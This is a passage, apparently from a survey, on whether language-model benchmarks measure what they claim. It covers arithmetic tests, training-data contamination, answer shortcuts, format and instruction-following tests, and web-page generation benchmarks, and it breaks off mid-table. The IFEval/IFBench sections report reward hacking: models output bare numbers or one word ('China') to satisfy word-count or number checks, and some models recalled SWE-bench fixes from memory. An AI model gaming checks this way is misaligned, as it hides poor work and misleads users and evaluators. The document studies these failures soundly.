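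The AIME's writers choose numbers that students can handle on paper. As Bean and colleagues note, success on such problems wouldn't predict how a model does with larger numbers. A model could score full marks on the AIME without showing that it can multiply 48,271 by 90,356. Each exam is also a small sample of 15 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 6.7 percentage points.

Language models are less accurate with larger numbers under some conditions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any steps, but that even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones this way. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models bare problems and let them write little more than the answer. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% right when neither number had more than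 two digits and 26.5% right when both had three.

Those models answered without written working or a calculator. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models do much better on hard arithmetic when they can reason at length, although they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Bolton and colleagues add that commercial models have improved and often pass large calculations to a tool. A company that gives its model a calculator can mostly ignore what the AIME leaves out, but anyone who wants to know how well the model calculates unaided should add items with larger numbers.

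### What GSM8K covers

Bean and colleagues also judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school math questions. That seems right, because its problems don't go beyond early algebra, a range narrow enough to describe. Cobbe and colleagues also avoided writing many problems from one template, a common practice that makes a dataset larger without adding much coverage.

The case for "logical reasoning" is much weaker. Cobbe and colleagues say the main difficulty is both interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps. Some problems also require everyday knowledge, such as the number of days in a week. Their models miscalculated so often that the team trained them to use a calculator. A wrong answer could therefore come from misreading, faulty reasoning, missing knowledge or miscalculation, and as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out, GSM8K's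 right-or-wrong marks don't separate these causes.

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a way to separate reasoning from arithmetic. They noticed that 94.9% of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000, so they took 100 of its problems and changed only the numbers, which made the arithmetic harder but kept the reasoning the same. In one original problem, Judy teaches five dance classes every weekday. In the most extreme version, she teaches 3,124,213.

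When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4o translated its solution into a short computer program and the researchers ran it. If the program gave the correct answer, the model had reasoned correctly but made a mistake carrying out the solution, such as a miscalculation. If the program was also wrong, they counted the mistake as a logical error. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

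For most models, logical errors rose with the size of the numbers, though they should have stayed constant. When the replacement numbers went from the same length as the originals to the millions, logical errors rose 14 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and about 4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The increase was close to zero for GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. So GSM8K's small numbers were an adequate sample for testing GPT-4o's reasoning on these problems, but they made some weaker models look better than they were. Part of the increase may come from the stories, since large numbers can make them implausible (one woman teaches three million classes a day) and this might confuse a model.

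### Answers from the training data

Even a fair sample of items measures the construct only if models need the ability to answer them. If the training data contained test items or close equivalents, which is called *contamination*, a model may answer correctly from memory instead.

Shrestha and colleagues found a hint of this in GSM8K. Some models made more logical errors when the numbers were changed, even if the new numbers were the same length. The largest gap was six points, on a set of only 100 original problems, and two models did slightly better on the changed versions. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence by comparing GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of new problems. According to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), they found that some models scored up to 8% higher on the old problems than on the new ones. A gap that size could reorder a leaderboard, but it doesn't overturn the conclusion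 that a model scoring above 90% can do school arithmetic.

OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Verified, which uses bugs from public software projects, by questioning the models. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and a human programmer's exact fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled fixes from other tasks.

For example, passing one task depends on knowing the project's history. Its tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software, which appears in the release notes. A skilled programmer who had never read those notes would be unlikely to guess the name.

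Developers try to delete test items from their training data, but their filters mostly look for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that pose the same task as a test item in different words. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the programming-contest site Codeforces. No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

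To measure the effect, they generated reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. They mixed these into ordinary training data at a rate of four per item in every 10,000 examples, then tested models on the other half of MuSR. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained on clean data. The models hadn't been trained on the test items, even in reworded form, so they must have learned something general about MuSR items.

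It is less clear whether they also got better at reasoning. In a related experiment with a heavier dose, Olmo 3 gained about 20 points on MuSR but none on TrueDetective, a benchmark of detective puzzles. Its initial TrueDetective score was only slightly above chance, though, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Reworded MBPP problems did raise the score on a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that the model learned some programming from them. The dose in the main experiment also came from MBPP, because Olmo 3's data contained no natural equivalents of MuSR items. The experiment therefore shows what contamination at that rate can do, but not that published MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

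Spiesberger and colleagues raise the objection to their own project that gains of this kind may be all users need if developers train models on examples of every common task. The objection is fair for a buyer whose work resembles the benchmark. It doesn't justify citing the score as evidence of reasoning, because that claim extends to problems unlike those in the training data.

Contamination is difficult to detect after training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately trained reasoning models on benchmark items with worked solutions. Scores rose sharply, yet almost every detection method did about as well as random guessing. A clean result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that contamination hasn't inflated a model's score.

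### Answers without the question or the picture

A *shortcut* is a way to get the right answer without using the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It can work even on items that no model has trained on. Multiple-choice tests are especially prone to shortcuts. Balepur and colleagues (2024), as summarized in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), gave models the answer choices without the question. In 11 of 12 settings, the models still beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

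When a model answers a multiple-choice item correctly without seeing the question, the test isn't always at fault. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a hidden question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three don't break down naturally, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer the inferred question. *BenchMarker*'s software therefore flags an item only when models find the answer from the choices and fail to reconstruct the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) also argues for reading models' reasoning before blaming the benchmark.

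That defense is harder to make when the construct is understanding images, because a model that infers the answer from the text may be reasoning very well without using the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the visual material. Without it, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading image model they compared it with and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average.

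The 70–80% figure exaggerates the problem somewhat because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing among five options would get about 20%. Subtracting that from both scores shows that the model kept about 57% of its advantage over chance, which is still far too much for a test of vision.

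Asadi and colleagues tried to repair three of the benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions. Luck could account for much of that, since at least one of three models guessing independently at random would be right on 49% of five-option questions. The remaining questions are the ones that all three models got wrong without the image. Even with the image, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing, perhaps because the text still led it to the same wrong answers. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned benchmarks only for comparing the models used to clean them.

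The size of the problem also differs greatly between domains. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports testing five models on image questions from ten domains, and at least one model answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in one domain and by 77.3 in another. A score from the first domain barely measures vision, even though its questions include images.

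## What rendering, layout and format tests measure

A model can pass some tests of instruction following without doing what the user asked, just as it can pass a badly made vision test without using the picture. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model answered a request with a full explanation, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers in the answer, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4." This got full marks because the scoring program only counted the numbers.

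A presentation test gives the same result for any two outputs with the same form, even if their content differs. Form means everything about an output that could stay the same if its answer changed, such as its syntax, length and layout.

### Parsing, obeying, rendering and resembling

The simplest presentation tests check whether an output parses as valid data. *StructEval* (2025), a benchmark of structured outputs, gives an output a syntax score of 1 if it parses or renders and 0 if it doesn't. It scores the presence of required elements separately.

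An output can be valid JSON and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents and returning them in JSON. Where a source described someone as a "country music artist", a response with "American country music artist" passed every check of the JSON, although the source didn't support "American". GPT-5.4 returned JSON with the required structure 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right. The two scores can also rank models differently. Schematron-8B scored higher than GLM-4.7 on valid JSON (98.7% to 96.5%) but lower on correct values (73.1% to 80.4%).

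Other presentation tests check whether an output obeys instructions about its form, such as a word limit. The two best-known collections of these tests are IFEval and IFBench.

A rendering test checks whether code produces something on the screen without an error. *Image Over Text* (2024) studied four systems that convert pictures of formulas into LaTeX, the code mathematicians use for typesetting. Depending on the system, 94.8% to 99.7% of outputs rendered, but 29% to 81% of formulas were entirely correct.

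Finally, some tests compare the rendered result with a reference image. They measure content as well as presentation, since an image shows both, but they tend to weight an error by how much of the picture it changes. A different background color can therefore count for more than a wrong digit in a repayment table, which alters only a few pixels. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) call visual fidelity "only the first layer of correctness" in *Beyond NL2Code*, a survey of models that write code for visual output. A chart that looks right can plot the wrong data, and the buttons on a web page that looks right may do nothing.

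### Two replacement checks

Two experiments show whether a test's result depends on content, form or both. The first replaces the content with wrong content in the same form. If the result is still "pass", the test checks only form. The second keeps the content and changes the form. If the result changes, form affects the score.

Suppose someone asks a model for a web page that calculates the monthly repayments on a $10,000 loan at 6% a year over three years and shows them in a table. The correct repayment is $304.22. A page that goes on charging interest on the full $10,000, as if the borrower had paid nothing back, gives $327.78. An evaluator might use any of three tests:

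- The layout test checks that the table appears and fits on the screen.
- The calculation test runs the page's repayment formula directly and compares the result with 304.22.
- The screenshot test reads the repayment off a picture of the page and compares that with 304.22.

| | Table displays properly | Table runs off the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Repayments right ($304.22) | Passes all three tests | Passes only the calculation test |
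| Repayments wrong ($327.78) | Passes only the layout test | Passes none |

Both checks start from the top left cell. The first moves down to a page that looks the same but overcharges the borrower by about $848 over the three years. The layout test still passes, so it checks only form. The second check moves right to a page with the correct formula but an unreadable table. The calculation test still passes, so form doesn't affect it. The screenshot test's result changes in both checks. Exact match on GSM8K is also sensitive to both content and form, since either a wrong number or a stray dollar sign can cause an answer to be marked wrong.

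One swap isn't always enough, so it helps to try both a small error and a gross one. If a test checks for the word "repayment" on the page, changing $304.22 to $327.78 won't affect the result, but replacing the whole page with a recipe will. The replacement also has to keep the same form, so $327.78 is a better choice than "about three hundred dollars".

The second check should use a new form that the instructions allow. If they don't specify how to write amounts of money, "304.22 USD" is as good as "$304.22", and a test that rejects it penalizes an arbitrary choice. If they require the dollar sign, the test is measuring format compliance.

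### IFEval and IFBench

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, including word limits, numbers of bullet points and a ban on commas. One prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered in fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. If we change that to Walt Disney, Ohio and 1950, the response still passes, because the program only counts words. Some other instructions come closer to testing content by requiring particular keywords, but a sentence can contain a keyword and still be false.

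Zhou and colleagues also ran into the problem that the second check detects. One instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model bolds those words by putting asterisks around them, a simple text comparison fails the response. They therefore report both a strict score and a loose one, which accepts a response if it passes after the program removes the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one. The loose score can wrongly pass a response that exceeds its word limit, because removing the first line may bring it under the limit. Even a test of form can therefore have construct-irrelevant variance, if it penalizes formatting that the instruction didn't mention.

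By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In response, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question. Leading models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its 25 types of instruction without learning a more general skill. That is plausible, since at least one developer had described building training data from IFEval's list. But Pyatkin and colleagues also picked constraints they expected to be challenging, so some of the gap is probably because IFBench is harder.

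IFBench's programs don't check whether the response answers the request either. Yoon and colleagues had three LLM judges separately rate how well responses did this, from 1 to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro's five-number answer got 2.00, while its answer to the same request without the constraint got 9.33. Among the leading models they tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. According to Yoon and colleagues, the comparison site Artificial Analysis nevertheless assesses instruction following by the constraint score alone.

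Some loss of quality is unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, which nobody could write well. The judges' instructions also reward depth and creativity, which a constraint can make difficult. Neither reason accounts for the loss of quality in the case of the five numbers, because the model had room for a whole explanation around them.

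The problem gets worse when developers use the same programs to train models. When Yoon and colleagues did this with five model configurations, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in a similar way, and its median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and earned the full reward.

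LIFT tasks address this by marking content in the same test. Each task asks for a document with a given outline, and most of the marks depend on whether each section covers what it should. When the model was trained on these tasks, none of its high-scoring responses had fewer than 30 words.

The drawback is that a person or a model has to judge the content. Goldstein and colleagues compared their LLM judge with people on 305 passages, and it accepted 45 of the 78 that people had rejected. A program that counts words doesn't make this kind of mistake, which is a large part of why evaluators like presentation tests.

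### The same check in different constructs

IFEval is a reasonable test of format compliance, but it doesn't measure knowledge of subjects such as ice rinks. Format requirements, like the communication skills in Messick's example, are part of some constructs but not others.

In *tool calling*, a model gets another program to do something, such as book a flight, by writing it a request, often in JSON. If a bracket is missing, the program can't read the request and doesn't book the flight, so writing valid JSON is part of the skill. In a chemistry quiz, "sodium chloride" is the right name for table salt with or without brackets around it, so a quiz that fails a model over a bracket is measuring formatting as well as chemistry.

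Benchmark makers don't always say whether format compliance is part of the capability they are testing. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight cybersecurity benchmarks treated it that way. They therefore stopped marking answers wrong for superficial differences in format, and used an LLM judge to find the answer in whatever form the model gave it.

Even in tool calling, producing valid JSON is a small part of the skill, since a request to book a flight to the wrong city can still be valid JSON. Developers can also use *constrained decoding*, in which software prevents the model from writing anything that would break the format. Valid JSON is then evidence about the whole system, so an evaluator testing whether the model can produce it unaided has to turn the software off.

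It isn't always obvious what counts as form. Singh and colleagues deliberately give no credit for the right values in the wrong order, because the order of items on a receipt or of speakers in a meeting is part of what the model should extract. But the order of someone's occupations may mean nothing, and in that case the rule penalizes a difference that most readers would ignore.

### A pelican on a bicycle

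*Pelicans on a bicycle* (Willison, 2024) describes a now-famous informal test that consists of a single prompt, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a text format for drawings, in which one line of code might draw a wheel by giving a circle's center and radius. Willison, a programmer, chose this prompt because he likes pelicans and doubted that the training data already contained such a drawing.

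Asking a model to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle tests spatial planning, even though people usually judge the results by eye. The model has to work out coordinates that put the pelican on the seat and its feet near the pedals. The replacement checks show that the picture is the content here. Anyone who knows the prompt would fail an equally well-drawn flamingo, but rewriting the code so that different commands draw the identical picture doesn't change the verdict. *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark* (Mehta, 2026) groups the test with other visual "demo-benchmarks" that fill social media when a new model comes out.

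The pelican test is weak because it has only one item and no agreed scoring rule. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) reported that a model small enough to run on his laptop had beaten Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. He presented this as a caution to anyone who had treated the test as a robust way to compare models.

Another worry was that AI companies might train on the prompt because it had become famous. Willison (2025) argued in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that they would get caught, because he would try other creatures on other vehicles and see whether the drawings were notably worse. Castillo (2026) ran that experiment in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* with seven models. Each model drew every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. An LLM judge rated the animal,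 the vehicle and the action in each drawing from 1 to 5.

The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations, but that may just be because pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw. Castillo therefore estimated how much better each company's model did on the famous combination than its other drawings and the difficulty of the subject would predict. No company had a statistically significant advantage, but the estimates were uncertain by about 0.6 points either way, so the analysis could have missed a modest boost.

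The experiment also couldn't detect whether a company had trained its model on SVG drawings in general, since all 48 combinations would improve together. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) offers some evidence on this. In its benchmark, models draw on a 24-by-24 grid using six custom commands, so they can't rely on SVG files they saw in training. Their layout scores were higher when they could use SVG instead. A model might score lower with the custom commands because it hasn't mastered them, so the benchmark includes a separate translation task to check for that.

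If the pelican test is meant to measure drawing in SVG, familiarity with SVG is part of the skill. But if it is meant to measure spatial planning, that familiarity is construct-irrelevant and inflates the scores of models that have it. A broader test such as *SVGenius* (2025) would be better for an evaluator interested in SVG, because its 2,377 items cover understanding and editing drawings as well as producing them.

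### Typesetting and slides

Typesetting is the skill of laying out text, so a test of it can be valid without checking what the text means. A page with text running into the margin is badly typeset however good the text is, and a typesetter isn't to blame if the author got a date wrong.

Horn and Keuper (2025), in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, used a check like this for another purpose, to produce pages in many layouts for testing software that reads PDFs. Their program filled each page with randomly generated text in four languages and random formulas from Wikipedia. It replaced any block that overflowed or caused a serious typesetting warning, so the resulting pages pass the check even though they are nonsense.

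A check for overflow warnings covers only part of typesetting. A page without overflow can still be unpleasant to read if its lines are too long or a heading is stranded at the bottom. Calling the absence of warnings "typesetting ability" would therefore be construct underrepresentation, even though the test measures nothing irrelevant.

Slide design is harder to separate from content, because a designer has to decide what the audience should notice first. If someone swaps the main finding with a footnote, the slide becomes a bad one, but its boxes and font sizes stay the same, so a program that looks for overlapping boxes won't detect the problem. Testing slide design properly requires a judge who reads the slide and knows what it is for.

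### Comparing formulas by their appearance

Formula recognition is the task of converting a picture of a formula into code. Contrary to the usual advice, comparing how the outputs look is fairer for this task than comparing the text of the code.

Many pieces of LaTeX code produce the same formula, so comparing a model's code with a stored answer can penalize a correct formula. *Image Over Text* uses (x+y)+z = x+(y+z) as an example. The stored answer uses `\left(` and `\right)` for the brackets, while a model might type plain brackets, which look identical on the page. Exact match gives the model 0, and BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that comes from machine translation, gives it 0.449 out of 1. In a second example, a model misreads the letter z as the digit 2 but writes its code in the same style as the stored answer, and BLEU gives it a higher score than the correct formula.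 These two examples amount to the replacement checks, and BLEU does badly on both.

*Image Over Text* proposes a measure called character detection matching (CDM). CDM renders both pieces of code, giving every symbol its own color so that software can locate it. It then pairs the symbols by identity, position and order, and throws out pairs in the wrong relative position, so that 2³ doesn't match 3². The score is twice the number of matched symbols divided by the total number of symbols in both formulas. If a model misread one of the 15 symbols in the formula above, the score would be 28/30, or about 0.93.

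To test CDM, its developers had GPT-4 rewrite the code of 50 formulas in five ways each, then confirmed by hand that every version looked the same. CDM gave all 250 versions a perfect score, while their BLEU scores varied. The choice of measure can also change which system ranks higher. On formulas from screenshots, BLEU put the commercial program Mathpix ahead of UniMERNet, 0.818 to 0.616, while CDM put UniMERNet slightly ahead, 0.946 to 0.924. The reference answers for those formulas were Mathpix output that people had corrected, so BLEU partly rewarded Mathpix for matching its own way of writing formula code.

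Rendering formulas before comparing them removes differences in coding style, but the comparison still measures appearance rather than meaning. Horn and Keuper had 30 people rate 250 pairs of formulas for whether the second preserved the meaning of the first. The correlation with human ratings was 0.34 for CDM, about 0 for text similarity and 0.78 for the best LLM judges. The study left out pairs that both CDM and the judge had scored as perfect, so CDM would probably do better on an ordinary mix. CDM also counts every wrong symbol equally, whereas people treat some errors as more serious than others. It gave 0.929 to a pair in which the numerator of a fraction had wrong digits. The three people who rated that pair gave it 1, 3 and 9 out of 10, so the human ratings aren't very consistent.

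In another test in *Image Over Text*, Mathpix had the highest CDM score on cropped formulas, but only 21% of its outputs were perfect, because many lacked the comma or period at the end. Whether the missing punctuation matters depends on how the output will be used. A publisher would want it, but someone searching a database for an equation wouldn't care.

### When a format score tracks ability

Suppose that, across fifty models, those that score high on following format instructions also score high on reasoning. Could the format test, which is far cheaper to run, be used to measure reasoning?

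The correlation between the two skills would only justify predicting one from the other, as in Cronbach and Meehl's example of sweating palms. That prediction could fail as soon as someone improved one skill without the other.

Pyatkin and colleagues did just that when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on format instructions. Its scores before and after were:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
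|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare the quality of chat responses. The model's arithmetic had hardly changed and its ordinary answers had become worse, but anyone who used IFEval as a stand-in for general ability would have concluded that the model had become much better.

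Some format instructions do require reasoning. For example, a model has to plan and count to keep two statements for every question throughout an essay. A score on that item is evidence about planning and counting under constraints, and it might be related to other kinds of reasoning. But the evaluator would have to show this with other tests of planning, as with any other construct.

### What presentation tests are good for

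Presentation tests are easy to run, and most produce the same result every time on the same output. This makes them good at catching regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. If the share of outputs that parse drops from 99% to 90% after an update, an engineer knows that something broke without grading any answers. Tests of form can also reveal problems with content. In Goldstein and colleagues' training run, a word count alone showed that the model had stopped writing real answers, although its reward was high.

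These tests also show whether a model's output will work with other software. Texify, one of the systems in *Image Over Text*, produced code that failed to render for about 5% of formulas. That failure rate matters to a publisher who feeds thousands of formulas into an automatic typesetting system, and a recognition accuracy score alone wouldn't reveal it.

Format compliance is also worth measuring in its own right, since people do ask for 200 words or a table with four columns. The result is easiest to use when it is reported separately from content. Singh and colleagues set a response's content score to zero if its JSON is invalid, but they also report the share of valid responses. Gemini 3 Flash got 77.3% for correct values and 93.9% for valid JSON, so invalid JSON lowered its content score by at most about six points, and most of its errors were wrong or missing values.

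## Generated web pages that look right but do not work

Benchmarks for generated web pages often give each page two scores, one for how closely it resembles a design and one for whether it works. These scores can differ widely. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements*, give the example of a shop with one page that lists products and another that shows a product in detail. A model can reproduce both pages faithfully but fail to connect them, so that clicking on a product does nothing even though a screenshot of the list matches the design.

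Pan and colleagues also measured how common such failures are. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with five models to build websites, then looked only at tests in which the evaluator could find and use the first button or field. Of these tests, 53.6% still failed on sites that run entirely in the browser, and 69.3% failed on full-stack sites, which also have a server and stored data.

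### How software scores appearance

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *1D-Bench*, built a benchmark of 204 tasks from designs that employees of the shopping company Alibaba had uploaded to an internal tool. A model receives a picture of the design and a file describing its structure, which may contain errors, and writes the code for the page. Software then opens the page, takes a screenshot and compares it with the design:

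S = 0.5 × image + 0.3 × elements + 0.2 × layout

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. The image part compares the two pictures as wholes, mainly with LPIPS, which uses an image-recognition network to estimate how different they look to a person.

For the elements part, text-recognition software finds the blocks of text in both pictures and pairs them up. Wording counts for 0.6 of a pair's similarity, position for 0.3 and size for 0.1, and the software accepts pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5. It matches photos and other blocks without text separately. The layout part measures how far each element is from its match. It divides the distance between their centers by the average diagonal of the two boxes and subtracts the result from 1. If both boxes have a diagonal of 200 pixels, a distance of 50 pixels gives 0.75, and a distance of 200 or more gives 0.

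Suppose the loan page design shows a repayment of $304.22, and the model's page shows $327.78 in the same place. Three of the seven characters agree, so the wording similarity is about 0.43 and the pair scores 0.6 × 0.43 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.66. The software accepts the match, and the page gets credit for a text block that states the wrong repayment.

Xu and colleagues checked their score against the preferences of 20 people, who compared pairs of pages made from 50 designs and tended to prefer the page with the higher score. But the researchers had made those pages by moving elements and changing style values, so the study provides little evidence about wrong numbers. 1D-Bench also does not test what happens when someone clicks.

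### How an agent tests function

*Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has 193 tasks based on real websites and uses a model as a tester. Each functional test gives the tester an objective, a list of actions and the conditions to check afterwards. For the loan page, the tester might have to type in the amount, rate and term, press "Calculate" and look for $304.22. The functional score is the share of tests that pass. For the visual score, a second model compares each page with its design, block by block.

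Both scores contain some error from the grader. People who reviewed 250 of the tester's verdicts agreed with 218 of them, so it was wrong about one time in eight. The visual judge's rankings correlated with people's rankings at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.78 between one person and another.

Scripted tests avoid the model's mistakes and are much faster. *InterWebCoder* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a small model and scored each page in about 2 seconds, compared with 130 seconds for an agent-based method. But each script finds a button by a particular name in the code, so a working button with a different name fails the test, much as a correct answer with a dollar sign fails a strict extraction rule. Before training, the small model's pages contained only 6.9% of the expected names and passed 0.75% of the test steps. An agent that finds buttons by looking at the page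 doesn't depend on these names.

A functional score can also cover less than its name suggests. In Vision2Web's 66 tasks for sites without a server, the tests mostly check whether links and buttons lead to the right pages. The tests for the 27 full-stack tasks also cover functions such as logging in, searching and saving data. GPT-5 in Claude Code passed 64.7% of the tests for sites without a server and 23.4% of those for full-stack sites.

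### A final score of 36.35

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IWR-Bench*, gave 28 models recordings of people using real websites, along with the sites' images, and asked the models to rebuild the sites. The 113 tasks contain 1,001 recorded actions. Software repeats these on the rebuilt site, and the functional score is the share that succeed. The visual score averages automatic measures of similarity with a judge model's rating. GPT-5 did best on both, with 24.39% for function and 64.25% for visual fidelity. The final score gives function a weight of 0.7 and appearance a weight of 0.3:

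0.7 × 24.39 + 0.3 × 64.25 = 17.07 + 19.28 = 36.35

Appearance has 30% of the weight but supplies 53% of GPT-5's score. It also affects comparisons between models, because visual scores range from 10.30% to 64.25%, while functional scores range only from 9.97% to 24.39%. Appearance accounts for about 16 of the 26 points between the first model and the last, and it changes the order of some models in between. GPT-5-mini completed more actions than Claude Sonnet 4 (23.18% versus 22.29%) but has a lower final score (33.27 versus 34.00).

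Chen and colleagues chose these weights by comparing the final score with five PhD students' ratings of the overall quality of 60 rebuilt sites. Of the weights tested, 0.7 for function brought the score closest to those ratings, with a correlation of 0.65. The final score is therefore a fair summary of people's overall opinion of a site, but it shouldn't be used to measure whether the site works.

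### Screens that nobody saw

The 64.25% is also an average over an incomplete set of screens. A failed action produces no screen to compare, so Chen and colleagues compute visual fidelity only for the screens that could be reached. These probably include most of the opening screens and fewer of the later ones. Models usually reproduce home pages reasonably well and do worse on the pages after them, according to He and colleagues. GPT-5's score would therefore be lower than 64.25% if it included the screens that could not be reached.

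If GPT-5's sites reached 24.39% of the screens, the same as the share of actions that succeeded, and every missing screen counted as zero, its visual score would fall to about 16% and its final score to about 22. This is a rough estimate, and the true figures would probably be somewhat higher, since most sites at least open.

We estimate that a perfect copy of the opening screen with no working parts would score higher than GPT-5. An average task has about nine actions, and opening the page counts as one, so the copy would get about 11% for function. It would get 100% for visual fidelity, which gives a final score of 0.7 × 11.1 + 0.3 × 100 = 37.8.

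Chen and colleagues tried accounting for the share of completed steps, but dropped this because it didn't separate the models well. That is a weak reason, since a score can separate models well and still measure the wrong thing. 1D-Bench counts failures by multiplying the average similarity of the pages that render by the share that render. With several rounds of editing, GLM-4.6V's rendered pages had an average similarity of 77.0, but only 6.8% of its pages rendered, so its final score was 5.2.

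The functional score may also be too generous. Only 403 of the 1,001 actions come with a statement of what should happen next. A click without one passes if the software can find the right element and click it. The test often catches a dead link at the next step, when the next element is missing, but it can miss the link if clicking it is the last action in the task.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

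Xiao and colleagues tested models available by August 2026 on IWR-Bench and on the Vision2Web tasks without a server. Four of their results follow, in percent.

| Model | IWR-Bench, function | IWR-Bench, visual | Vision2Web, function | Vision2Web, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 80.00 | 65.51 | 76.04 | 38.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.83 | 65.00 | 58.99 | 36.17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.19 | 69.19 | 42.31 | 30.27 |
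| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.48 | 63.03 | 36.02 | 50.01 |

On IWR-Bench, the gap has narrowed for three of these models and reversed for GPT-5.6-Luna. Nearly all the change is in functional scores. GPT-5.6-Luna's visual score is about one point above GPT-5's, but its functional score is more than three times as high. Its sites' appearance has probably improved by more than that one point, because its visual score covers many later screens that GPT-5's sites never reached.

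Some of the gain in function may come from an easier task, because Xiao and colleagues turned each recording into a series of pictures showing the site before and after each action, whereas GPT-5 had to find those moments in the recording. But the pictures alone aren't enough for a high score, since Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, scored 9.38% for function with the same pictures.

The visual scores in the table would be a poor guide to which model builds working sites. On IWR-Bench, the visual scores are within about six points of one another, while the functional scores range from 38% to 80%. Qwen3.8-27B has the best visual score but completes only about half as many actions as GPT-5.6-Luna. On Vision2Web, Gemini 3.7 Flash ranks first of the four models for appearance and last for function.

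In He and colleagues' original tests on Vision2Web, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5 running in a coding tool called OpenHands, already scored higher for function (66.7%) than for appearance (46.5%) on sites without a server. This need not contradict IWR-Bench. Vision2Web averages its visual score over all the designs in a task, and a site that won't start lowers the average because it gets zeros. More generally, a percentage of passed tests and a rating of resemblance are on different scales, so the difference between them on one benchmark has no fixed meaning. It is safer to compare how models rank on each score, or how each score changes over time.

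*VISTA* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found less progress. It tested four AI systems on building ten kinds of web application, such as a job board and a chat service. Human annotators had marked 3,253 buttons, links and other controls on the designs. Each control in the finished application gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for being in the right place and one for behaving correctly. A separate measure, CLIP, compares the overall look of the screenshots.

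| System | Visual similarity (CLIP) | Behavior | Location × behavior |
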